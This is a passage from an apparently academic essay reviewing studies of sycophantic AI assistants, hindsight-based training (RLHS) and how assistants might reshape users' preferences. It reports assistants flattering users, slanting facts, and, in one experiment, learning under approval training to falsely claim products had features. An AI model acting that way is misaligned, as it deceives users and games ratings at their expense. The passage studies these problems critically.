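Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths reach a similar result in a different way in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Suppose a hundred people have seen the same limited evidence and formed different hypotheses to explain it, and twenty of them are right. An unbiased chatbot shows each person examples drawn from the world, and as the examples accumulate, everyone who considers the true hypothesis possible moves towards it. A sycophantic chatbot shows each person the examples they would expect if their own hypothesis were true. Everyone becomes more confident in their hypothesis, but still only about twenty are right.

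The proof concerns the average effect of one example. Let h be a hypothesis, d<sub>0</sub> the original evidence and d<sub>1</sub> the example from the chatbot. If people state each hypothesis as often as the evidence warrants, then

average of p(h | d<sub>0</sub>, d<sub>1</sub>) = p(h | d<sub>0</sub>)

The two sides are equal because each example appears exactly as often as people expect, given their beliefs, so on average they have no reason to change their minds. This average doesn't show that each person keeps receiving support for the hypothesis they happened to state.

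Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people recruited online, using a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it. The rule was only that all three numbers were even, though a natural guess is "numbers that go up by two". A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sequences. After each of the three sequences, participants stated a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

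The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Even numbers that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Even numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

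People who talked to the unmodified chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences. They also became slightly more confident, though nearly all of them were wrong. Most people who saw random sequences failed too, but they lost most of their confidence.

The difference in discovery rates between people who saw fitting sequences (8.4%) and those who saw contradicting ones (14.1%) could easily be chance. But the two kinds of sequence differed in their effects on confidence by 1.04 standard deviations, and by convention 0.8 is already large. In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting sequences, so the groups were not perfectly comparable by the end.

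A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to make them feel intelligent and correct, and 11.8% of them found the rule. They did no worse than the people who used the unmodified chatbot, which suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the praise did. Every sequence that fitted a participant's guess also fitted the true rule, so these participants were misled by true examples, much like the simulated users of the truthful chatbot.

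The puzzle favours this outcome because the natural guess is narrower than the true rule. Someone who believes "up by two" and sees 8-10-12 can't discover their mistake from that example. Looking for examples that fit a guess is sensible in other circumstances, such as when what one is looking for is rare. It is also unclear whether training on approval caused the unmodified chatbot's behaviour. Batista and Griffiths suggest other possible causes, including that the model treats a stated guess as a request to verify it.

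The experiment complicates the argument that an assistant can safely develop Nadia's idea as long as it doesn't judge it. Suppose she thinks the café will succeed because the street is busy, and asks for some comparable cafés. If the assistant lists four that do well on busy streets, she will probably feel surer of her theory, even though the assistant hasn't endorsed it. A list that included a café that failed on a busy street would be more useful. Batista and Griffiths accept that following the user's lead is often right in creative work, so the defender's argument is stronger for choosing a menu than for predicting the takings.

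### Political opinions

People have little personal stake in the 2-4-6 puzzle, and they may respond differently when they care about the question. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinion with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. In the design described in Tech Policy Press's *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated how much they supported gun control and how certain they were, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to groups.

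Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot also came to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants consistently preferred the agreeable chatbot.

They also thought it was unbiased, while they saw the disagreeable one as highly biased. This kind of misjudgement would lead Nadia to put her assistant's rate of false agreement at 30% when it is really 80%. People tend to regard support for their views as simple accuracy, so they have little reason to suspect the source.

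Rathje and colleagues traced the change in attitudes to one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment to validation. If that is right, Nadia may be pleased by one part of an answer and misled by another. An assistant could tell her that it understands why she wants to leave her job and then give her the figures for and against leaving. This would help a defender of the confirming assistant, who could give up the slanted facts and keep the kindness. It may be difficult in practice, since training models to be friendlier also made them less accurate in the earlier work on warm models.

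A more extreme opinion isn't necessarily a worse one. These experiments measured extremity and certainty rather than accuracy, so they couldn't show whether someone who moved from mild to strong support for gun control had made a mistake. The case for distortion rests on people becoming more certain after a short conversation that gave them only one side. The paper was also still an unreviewed preprint when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

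### Quarrels with other people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge their own behaviour in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, all by writers whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, eleven language models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. The table gives the average effect of the supportive reply relative to the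 critical one, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a friendly or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

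The effects were smallest for real quarrels, where participants had their own feelings and memories to weigh against the chatbot's opinion. Even then, participants felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. Cheng and colleagues also found that, in letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

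Neither a friendly tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI detectably changed these judgements. Participants trusted the supposed AI less than the supposed human and thought its replies were worse, but it influenced them just as much. Supportive replies had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. These replies also tended to leave out the other person's point of view, which may be part of why they made people less willing to apologize.

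Participants nonetheless rated the quality of the supportive replies 9–15% higher. In the live chat, they also reported 8–9% more trust in the supportive chatbot and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologize.

The chatbot's support may explain only part of these effects, because the live chat experiment compared support with condemnation. According to the 2025 preprint of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one version of the chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the difference in willingness to apologize may have come from the critical version making people feel guilty, and part of the difference in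 trust from people disliking a machine that condemned them after hearing one side of the story. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

Another limitation of the experiments with real quarrels is that no outsider judged who was at fault. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants who became surer that they were right may have been right. For the imagined quarrels, the forum's readers had judged who was at fault, but the participants were playing a part. Each kind of experiment makes up for a weakness in the other, and together they make a fairly good case that taking someone's side changes how they see a quarrel, compared with criticizing them. They provide less evidence about the effects of an ordinary assistant that is merely too agreeable.

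The findings still weaken the argument that flattery is a competent adult's own business. Nadia is mainly risking her own savings when she asks for praise of her café. But if she asks whether she was right to shout at her sister and the assistant says yes, her sister, who never chose the assistant, may not get an apology.

### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added the missing neutral comparison. Their team included researchers who had worked on the warm models, as well as Cheng and Lee. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* reports five experiments with 3,075 people in the United States. All the assistants used the same version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic one was instructed to agree with the user and support their views. For the neutral one, a second pass through the model removed any validating language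 from each reply.

In another experiment on conflict, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so the results don't contradict each other, but this finding makes it more likely that some of the earlier effect came from the accuser.

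The main experiments looked at how people regard those close to them. When 228 people rated the help they wanted with a personal problem, they wanted much more understanding and reassurance from a friend or relative than from an AI, but about as much practical information from each. Another 391 people discussed a problem with one of the assistants. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it higher for the understanding and reassurance that people usually look for in friends, by 0.54 and 0.73 standard deviations respectively, but not significantly higher for information.

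Another 592 people named someone they would normally have asked about their problem. After talking to the sycophantic assistant, they expected it to take slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

The longest experiment lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 people. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations about personal matters, and the researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something of doubtful wisdom, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. One group had a sycophantic assistant, one a neutral assistant, one an assistant that questioned their views, and a control group had none. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group:

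- showed a smaller preference for close friends and family over the assistant as a source of advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale;
- reported lower satisfaction with their social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of seven;
- spent about as much time with other people;
- were no more certain of their views, and no less intellectually humble.

The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned it as an exploratory measure. They think satisfaction fell because the sycophantic assistant made participants feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did. On average, participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the assistant, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The explanation fits the data but is less certain than the drop itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the assistants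 but could not assign the feeling of being understood.

The experiment lasted three weeks, which is long for an experiment but much shorter than Nadia's two years. The assistants also kept no memory of earlier conversations. Participants still felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic one, and an assistant that remembered them might have a stronger effect. Almost all the evidence is self-reported, including how much time participants spent with others and what they did after the conversations. The best evidence about their conduct indicates that they had not withdrawn from anyone.

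These results give some support to Nielsen and Osler's worry that heavy users could drift away from other people while still feeling they have company. The sycophantic group had become slightly less satisfied with the people who might have corrected them, though they hadn't drifted away. If Nadia feels she has already talked the café through, she may not ring her sister, who would have asked about the rent.

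The most favourable result for the good-extension view comes from an experiment in which 500 people tried all three kinds of assistant, unlabelled and in random order, then chose one to continue with. Most of them (54.6%) chose the sycophantic assistant, and they tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Since everyone had tried all three, unfamiliarity with the alternatives doesn't explain the preference for flattery. But participants chose after exchanging only three messages with each assistant and before experiencing any consequences of their choice, so the result is good evidence of momentary approval but weak evidence of reflective endorsement.

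The three-week experiment also bears on whether an assistant becomes part of its user's mind, though it can't settle the question. Agreement made people more inclined to turn to the assistant, and constant use is one of the trust-and-glue conditions. If meeting those conditions is enough, flattery can help make an assistant part of someone's mind without improving its advice, as the distorting-extension view would predict. Someone who thinks trust must be earned would say instead that these people are relying more on an outside source without good reason to trust it.

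## Whether later judgement can replace immediate approval

In the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people picked the sycophantic assistant after exchanging three messages with each kind. The researchers did not ask them a month later whether they still thought they had chosen well. Researchers could use such later judgements to measure how far momentary approval departs from reflective interest, and developers could try to train assistants on them instead of on immediate approval. But using an assistant for a month may also change the person making the judgement.

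### Accuracy that people liked less

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured a simpler gap between how accurate an assistant is and how much people like it. They made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by changing only its instructions. The objective version had to judge claims on their merits and keep to its answer unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The "soft-sycophantic" version looked for ways the user might be right and criticized very gently, while the "hard-sycophantic" version put agreement ahead of accuracy. The default version had no special instructions.

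All four versions answered 53–54% of ordinary knowledge questions correctly. They differed greatly on another set of questions, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, each with one of the four versions. Another 198 people wrote two emails, including a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from the assistant.

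| | Objective | Default | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions that changed the person's opinion rating | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions that left the person less confident | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Average improvement in emails, on a scale of 0 to 5 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

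After the policy discussions, people rated the objective version 3.76 out of five for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on average, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. They also found it less respectful, although it was instructed to stay respectful. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default, which already often agreed with users. Naveed and Fain detected no difference between the versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails. People lost confidence more often with the objective version than with the default, but the evidence for a difference across all four versions was borderline.

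So the version that best resisted pressure was the one people liked least. Their approval didn't track accuracy, but it may still have matched their reflective interests. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions with a simulated user, and satisfaction in discussions that had no correct answer, so nobody in the experiment chose a wrong answer over a right one. The instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its readiness to agree, so people may have disliked its tone rather than its disagreement. A participant who found the objective version cold could think about it for a month, learn that its feedback led to no better emails, and still prefer the default.

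Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people most often mentioned wanting from AI. This answer is closer to a considered wish, but it is very general. To find out what people want on reflection, researchers need to ask them about a particular answer again after they have learned more.

### The same answer two days later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected both immediate and later ratings with a browser extension called BITE. The extension detects when a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini concerns something the person may act on, such as shopping, travel or homework, and asks for ratings straight away. It then checks the person's Gmail for a message, such as a booking confirmation, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation. When it finds one, it shows the person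 the original answer and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, mostly about homework, and collected both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart.

| What people rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change (five-point scale) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | over 0.1 |
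| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | over 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

On average, people rated the answers lower on every measure, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant. That is weak evidence, because five independent tests would produce at least one such result about 23% of the time even if nothing had changed. The ratings also came from only eight people, and asking someone whether they would now rate an answer differently encourages them to find a reason to. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call their findings exploratory. The study shows that researchers can collect delayed ratings in ordinary life, and it gives tentative evidence that trust falls.

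The interviews show more about why people changed their minds. One participant confidently emailed colleagues ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied. Another cooked from a recipe the assistant had written, needed YouTube to make sense of it, and ended up with less food than expected. A third raised their ratings after reading several papers for a school project. All three had learned something in the meantime, so their later judgements were also better informed.

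The person who tried the recipe also said that the repeated surveys had made them notice how affirming the assistant was, and that they now took its feedback less seriously. Asking for a later judgement can therefore change it. This might help Nadia, but it makes it harder to know what she would have thought if nobody had asked.

A later rating also reveals little about a person's reasons. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points out that people often know which option they prefer, such as nachos over salad, without knowing how they came to prefer it. It therefore recommends combining people's reports with data on their behaviour and other signs of how they feel. Nadia might come to dislike the word "excellent" without realizing that the missing rent was the problem, and a developer who saw only her lower rating wouldn't know what to change.

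### Regret in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm and regret on a much larger scale. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week of December 2025. (Sharma and McCain were both at Anthropic when the paper appeared.)

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Nadia, for example, could wrongly believe that her savings will last, adopt the assistant's view that boldness matters more than security, or send a resignation letter that the assistant wrote and that doesn't say what she means. It's rarely clear from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential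 for these harms. They had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the relevant conversations on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The assistant most often distorted beliefs by sycophantic validation, rather than by inventing facts. In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that the user had already adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% there were signs that the user had already acted against their own values. Some users sent messages that the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

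This kind of regret is a later judgement that users give unprompted, which avoids one weakness of the browser study. But researchers can see it only if users return to the same conversation to express it, so Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably a minimum. The grading is also uncertain. Claude's grades were within one level of human grades more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because someone who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every grade except "severe".

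In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. This is fairly direct evidence that people approve of exchanges that may work against their own values. It isn't conclusive, because potential harm may never occur, and people who click a rating button may not be typical users. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. A user who lets the assistant choose their words, and would still do so after careful thought, may have lost nothing they care about.

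Signs of actual harm were more common among users who treated the assistant as an authority or were strongly attached to it. These users probably come close to the automatic acceptance that the extended mind thesis requires. But people in trouble may be more inclined to defer, so the association doesn't show that deference caused the harm.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On invented prompts, it sometimes scored the answer with more potential for harm higher. Making honesty a training goal therefore doesn't reliably solve the problem when people still judge each answer as they read it.

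### What people would like to want

Developers could also ask people about their considered wishes in advance. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) describes a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people that tested recommendation systems based on either people's actual preferences or their ideal ones, meaning what they would ideally like to choose. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off, thought their time better spent and were willing to pay more for the service.

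An ideal preference, such as Nadia's request to be challenged, is much like the desires about desires that Frankfurt described. The experiment suggests that an assistant that honored her request might please her less that night but still leave her feeling better served. The payment result also suggests that a company wouldn't necessarily lose money by respecting such requests.

The comparison has limits, because a recommendation system only has to choose among things that already exist. If someone wants to watch fewer celebrity videos and more documentaries, the system can change the mixture. Nadia's assistant has to work out which of her plans are weak. Even if it knows that she wants to hear about weak plans, it needs information about consequences to judge whether the café is one of them.

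### Training on hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", in which evaluators see a simulated result of an answer before they rate it. In ordinary training on approval, people rate an answer before seeing its results, so they have to guess what those will be, and the answer itself can influence their guess. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by making people too hopeful.

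In their main example, a shopper asks an assistant about three products, such as televisions. Training works as follows:

1. The assistant sees a full list of each product's features, and the shopper has to ask about them.
2. After the conversation, the shopper buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A simulator, called a world model, works out what happens next. For example, the shopper may find that the new television lacks the 8K resolution they needed.
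4. An evaluator who knows this result compares two such conversations and picks the better one.
5. The developer trains the assistant on these choices, with or without a separate reward model.

Standard training leaves out the simulated result. In the experiments, a large language model acted as the shopper, the evaluator and the simulator, so no real person experienced the outcomes. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course.

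They express the difference between the two methods as two ways of estimating how well things will go for the user:

foresight value = expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected benefit, given what the world model predicts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful café is worth +1 to Nadia, a failed one −1 and keeping her job 0, and that the café has a 20% chance of success. If the assistant says "excellent", she thinks the chance is 90% and expects a benefit of 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If it gives her the true figure, she keeps her job and expects 0. Immediate feedback favours the praise. Feedback given in hindsight favours the true figure on average, because the praise leads her to open a café with an expected value of 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6.

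The simulator doesn't have to be perfect. If it put the chance of success at 40%, praise would still score −0.2 and lose. If it put the chance at 60%, praise would score higher than the alternative, and training would reward bad advice. But as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's instructions, the assistant can't raise the simulator's estimate by praising the plan, so it has no incentive to cause such errors.

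Liang and colleagues scored shoppers' outcomes from −1 to 1. Buying a product that didn't meet the shopper's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a £500 television scored 0.8 if a £400 one would have done. In the shopping simulation, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction, but the outcome score fell below zero as the assistant learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. Training on ratings given with hindsight raised both.

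They then tested two trained assistants with 200 people. Each person had a requirement to meet, asked an assistant about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return their purchases.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
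| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well shoppers did (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People could barely tell the two assistants apart before they learned the results, so a trial that asked only for immediate ratings would have missed the difference. The ratings also suggest that an honest assistant needn't annoy its users much. Naveed and Fain's results were less encouraging, but their objective assistant contradicted people's opinions, while Liang and colleagues' mostly gave information about products.

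This is good evidence that hindsight can correct approval based on a false belief about a product, but weaker evidence about sycophancy in general. The assistants trained on shopping were also scored on a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better. The original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.700, and the one trained on hindsight 0.667. These differences are in the expected direction but small.

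Hindsight also depends on which results people get to see. In the experiment with real shoppers, people who bought nothing learned nothing more. If the assistant had wrongly told someone that no television met their requirement, they would have had no reason to lower their rating. An assistant that talked Nadia out of a good café might also escape blame, because she would never see the café succeed. Liang and colleagues' simulations also include a version that gives evaluators the full information. This could correct the problem if the simulator could predict how the other choice would have gone.

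### Effects that no single answer reveals

Many of an assistant's effects on its user appear only after months and may not come from any single answer, whereas a shopper can check a television's resolution within minutes. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment myopia" to mean training on immediate preferences while neglecting longer-term consequences. The paper proposes "long-horizon alignment", which would also count effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of self.

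In one cited study, cancer specialists who used AI for a year became more productive at first, but their expertise gradually declined. Training an assistant on hindsight judgements of individual answers might not prevent such a loss, because every answer could be correct and useful at the time. Nadia's assistant could give her sound verdicts on fifty plans and still leave her less able to judge the next one herself. Whether this matters to her depends on whether she wanted to keep that ability.

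Denton and colleagues take a warning from recommendation systems, which companies first designed to attract clicks. The companies then learned that what people click on often doesn't serve their longer-term interests. Many turned to "long-term value", but measured it mainly by whether people kept using the service, which they may also do because they are addicted. If a developer rewarded an assistant because Nadia was still using it after a year, the assistant could earn that reward by making her dependent on it. Measuring later helps only if developers measure something she would care about.

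Denton and colleagues propose a research programme and don't test a trained assistant. They want developers to treat immediate usefulness and long-term well-being as separate goals, find out when the two conflict, and state whose welfare counts and over what period. They recognize the danger of paternalism and don't want developers to impose one fixed idea of a good life. Turning a year of someone's life into a training signal may be the harder problem. Diaries and repeated surveys are slow and expensive, their results usually arrive after developers have built the model, and the assistant is only one of many influences on the user.

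*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the assistant as an intervention and measuring its effects on people with methods from the behavioural sciences. Controlled experiments lasting weeks can separate an assistant's effects from other influences on people's lives, but participants drop out, and those who know they are being recorded may behave differently. Records of many conversations can also show patterns that don't appear in a single one. A user who mentions depressive thoughts once may be having a bad day, but one who mentions them more and more over several months may be in serious trouble.

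Such methods could show that Nadia's confidence in her plans had risen over two years, or that she consulted her sister less, but not, by themselves, whether these changes were good for her. We need a standard to judge that, and the obvious one is her own opinion of the changes at the end of the two years.

### An assistant that changes its user's standards

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on how users rate it after five years. The assistant could earn a high rating by giving good advice or by changing what users count as good advice. For example, if Nadia gradually stops caring whether anyone challenges her, she may sincerely endorse an assistant that never challenged her.

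This can happen without the assistant planning it. Training favours whatever behaviour leads to high ratings, so if agreeable answers make people less demanding, training on later ratings will favour agreeable answers for that reason too. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that people's views of their own personality can drift towards a chatbot's traits without their noticing. This is the kind of influence the worry depends on, though the evidence is far from showing that an assistant can rewrite someone's values.

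People also revise their standards without any help. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences had been weak or uncertain. People also tend to persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Once Nadia has resigned and signed a lease, she may think better of the advice that led her there, whether or not it was good. (In the browser study most revised ratings went the other way, but few of those decisions were as hard to reverse as a resignation.)

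RLHS largely avoids this problem because Liang and colleagues assume that the user's preferences are fixed, and their simulated evaluator hasn't spent years with the assistant. This protects the judgement from the assistant's influence, but it also means the method can't show whether a change in what someone wants is an improvement.

Kanwal and Tran make such changes part of their model. At each time t, the model contains the state of the world, the person's beliefs and the person's preferences, θ<sub>t</sub>. The preferences range from passing wants to lasting values, and the assistant's behaviour can affect all of them. One of the conditions that an acceptable assistant has to meet is "reflective endorsement":

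D(τ; θ<sub>T</sub>) ≤ ε

τ is everything that happens up to a final time T, and D is the person's dissatisfaction with it, judged by θ<sub>T</sub>, the preferences they have at T. ε is the most dissatisfaction we allow. Dissatisfaction is high if the person, looking back, would have preferred some readily available alternative. The condition captures what is wrong with an answer that Nadia likes that night and regrets a month later. But if the assistant has changed θ<sub>T</sub>, it has also changed the standard used to judge what it did.

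### Which preferences should judge?

An invented example shows how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose that a life with a pleasing assistant scores 9 for comfort and 2 for frankness, a life with a frank assistant scores 5 and 8, and a life with no assistant scores 6 and 5. Nadia's overall score is the average of the two scores, weighted by how much she cares about each. Her weight for frankness starts at 0.7. After five years it would be 0.2 with the pleasing assistant, 0.8 with the frank one and 0.6 with none.

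| Preferences used to judge | Weight on frankness | Pleasing assistant | Frank assistant | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's at the start | 0.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| After five years without an assistant | 0.6 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| After five years with the pleasing assistant | 0.2 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| After five years with the frank assistant | 0.8 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 5.2 |

If we judge each assistant by the preferences Nadia would have after living with it, the pleasing one scores 7.6 and the frank one 7.4. A developer who trained for the highest final endorsement would therefore choose the pleasing assistant. It would also meet Kanwal and Tran's condition of reflective endorsement, because by then Nadia wouldn't want to swap it for either alternative. Yet it is the worst of the three options by her original preferences.

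Judged by Nadia's original preferences, the frank assistant clearly does better, 7.1 to 4.1, and the pleasing one gains nothing by changing what she values. But this standard also counts against changes for the better. Suppose Nadia had begun with a weight of 0.2, and the frank assistant had persuaded her to value criticism by repeatedly saving her from expensive mistakes. Her original preferences would still favour the pleasing assistant, even though she could now give good reasons for having changed her mind. People who take up music or have children often come to care about things they didn't value before, and few would want their earlier preferences to be decisive.

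We could instead use the preferences Nadia would have developed without the assistant. This standard still includes changes that come from growing older and learning from other people, and the frank assistant again scores higher, by 6.8 to 4.8. But nobody can observe those preferences. Experiments can estimate how an assistant changes people on average, but not how Nadia would have turned out without one. Those preferences wouldn't be free of influence either, since her sister, her employer and advertisements would have affected them.

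Nadia might come closer to this standard if she spent a month without her assistant before judging it. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment before the 2018 American elections in which people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. But Nadia's old standards might not return in a month, and she might miss the assistant mainly because it holds two years of her notes.

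Carroll and colleagues, whose work Kanwal and Tran describe, considered a cautious rule that avoids choosing among the sets of preferences a person might come to have. Under this rule, an assistant is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set. In the example, the pleasing assistant fails by three of the four sets. The frank one also fails, because after five years of pleasing answers Nadia would slightly prefer no assistant to a frank one, by 5.8 to 5.6, so only doing nothing passes. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often give this result in practice.

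Carroll and colleagues also point out that existing methods already give priority to what a person wants or thinks at a particular time, usually implicitly. Systems trained to imitate people favour the preferences those people showed at the start. Training on human feedback favours their judgement after the interaction, and recommendation systems favour whatever engages them at the moment. A developer who moves from immediate to later approval therefore replaces one controversial choice with another.

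### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran supplement final endorsement with a limit on how far, and how fast, an assistant may move a person's preferences away from where they would have been under some baseline, such as having no assistant. In the example, Nadia's weight on frankness after five years differs from the baseline by 0.4 with the pleasing assistant and by 0.2 with the frank one. A limit of 0.3 on this difference alone would exclude the pleasing assistant and permit the frank one.

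But a limit of 0.1 would exclude both, and the theory doesn't determine which limit is right. It also leaves the choice of baseline open. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for education the right comparison may be with a human tutor, who is supposed to change what students care about. If Nadia's baseline were five years with a candid mentor who raised her weight on frankness to 0.8, the frank assistant would count as having no influence. Kanwal and Tran accept that leaving people alone is a poor baseline when their preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

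Another of their conditions, "epistemic integrity", is easier to apply to Nadia because it requires no view about her deepest values. It requires that the assistant not, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. If Nadia likes agreeable answers partly because she wrongly believes that her plans usually succeed, and the assistant strengthens this belief, it fails the condition whatever she later says. The condition also fits the test of informed judgement, which is whether she would still approve after hearing the figures.

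The condition doesn't cover changes of taste that don't rest on any error. Suppose Nadia knows exactly how often her plans fail and how training has biased the assistant, but after five years she prefers comfort to criticism. People do change in this way, and their new tastes can count without proof that every influence on them was neutral. It would still be troubling if a developer profited from the change and had trained the assistant to bring it about. Her endorsement would then be poor evidence that the assistant was good for her, because she would have given it whether or not it was.

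Later judgement is most useful when the assistant has had little chance to shape it. Within days, a user may discover that an answer was bad from the result of a purchase, a forgotten figure or a message that a colleague misunderstood. To rely on judgements made years later, a developer would also need to record what users wanted at the start, compare them with people who had not used the assistant, and check whether users' factual beliefs had become less accurate. If this evidence supports the user's verdict, the verdict deserves a good deal of confidence, but if it doesn't, the developer can't settle the matter by taking the most recent rating.

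### How the three positions would regard such an assistant

A defender of the good-extension view should welcome hindsight training. The main complaint against the confirming assistant was that it satisfied Nadia's mood at the expense of her considered wishes, and training on later judgement is meant to serve those wishes directly. She could still ask for a pep talk before an interview, because she would presumably approve of it afterwards. But if reflective endorsement is enough to make an assistant a good extension, then the pleasing assistant in the example is one too. To avoid this, the defender needs a condition about how the endorsement came about, which makes it harder to say that Nadia's own approval settles the matter.

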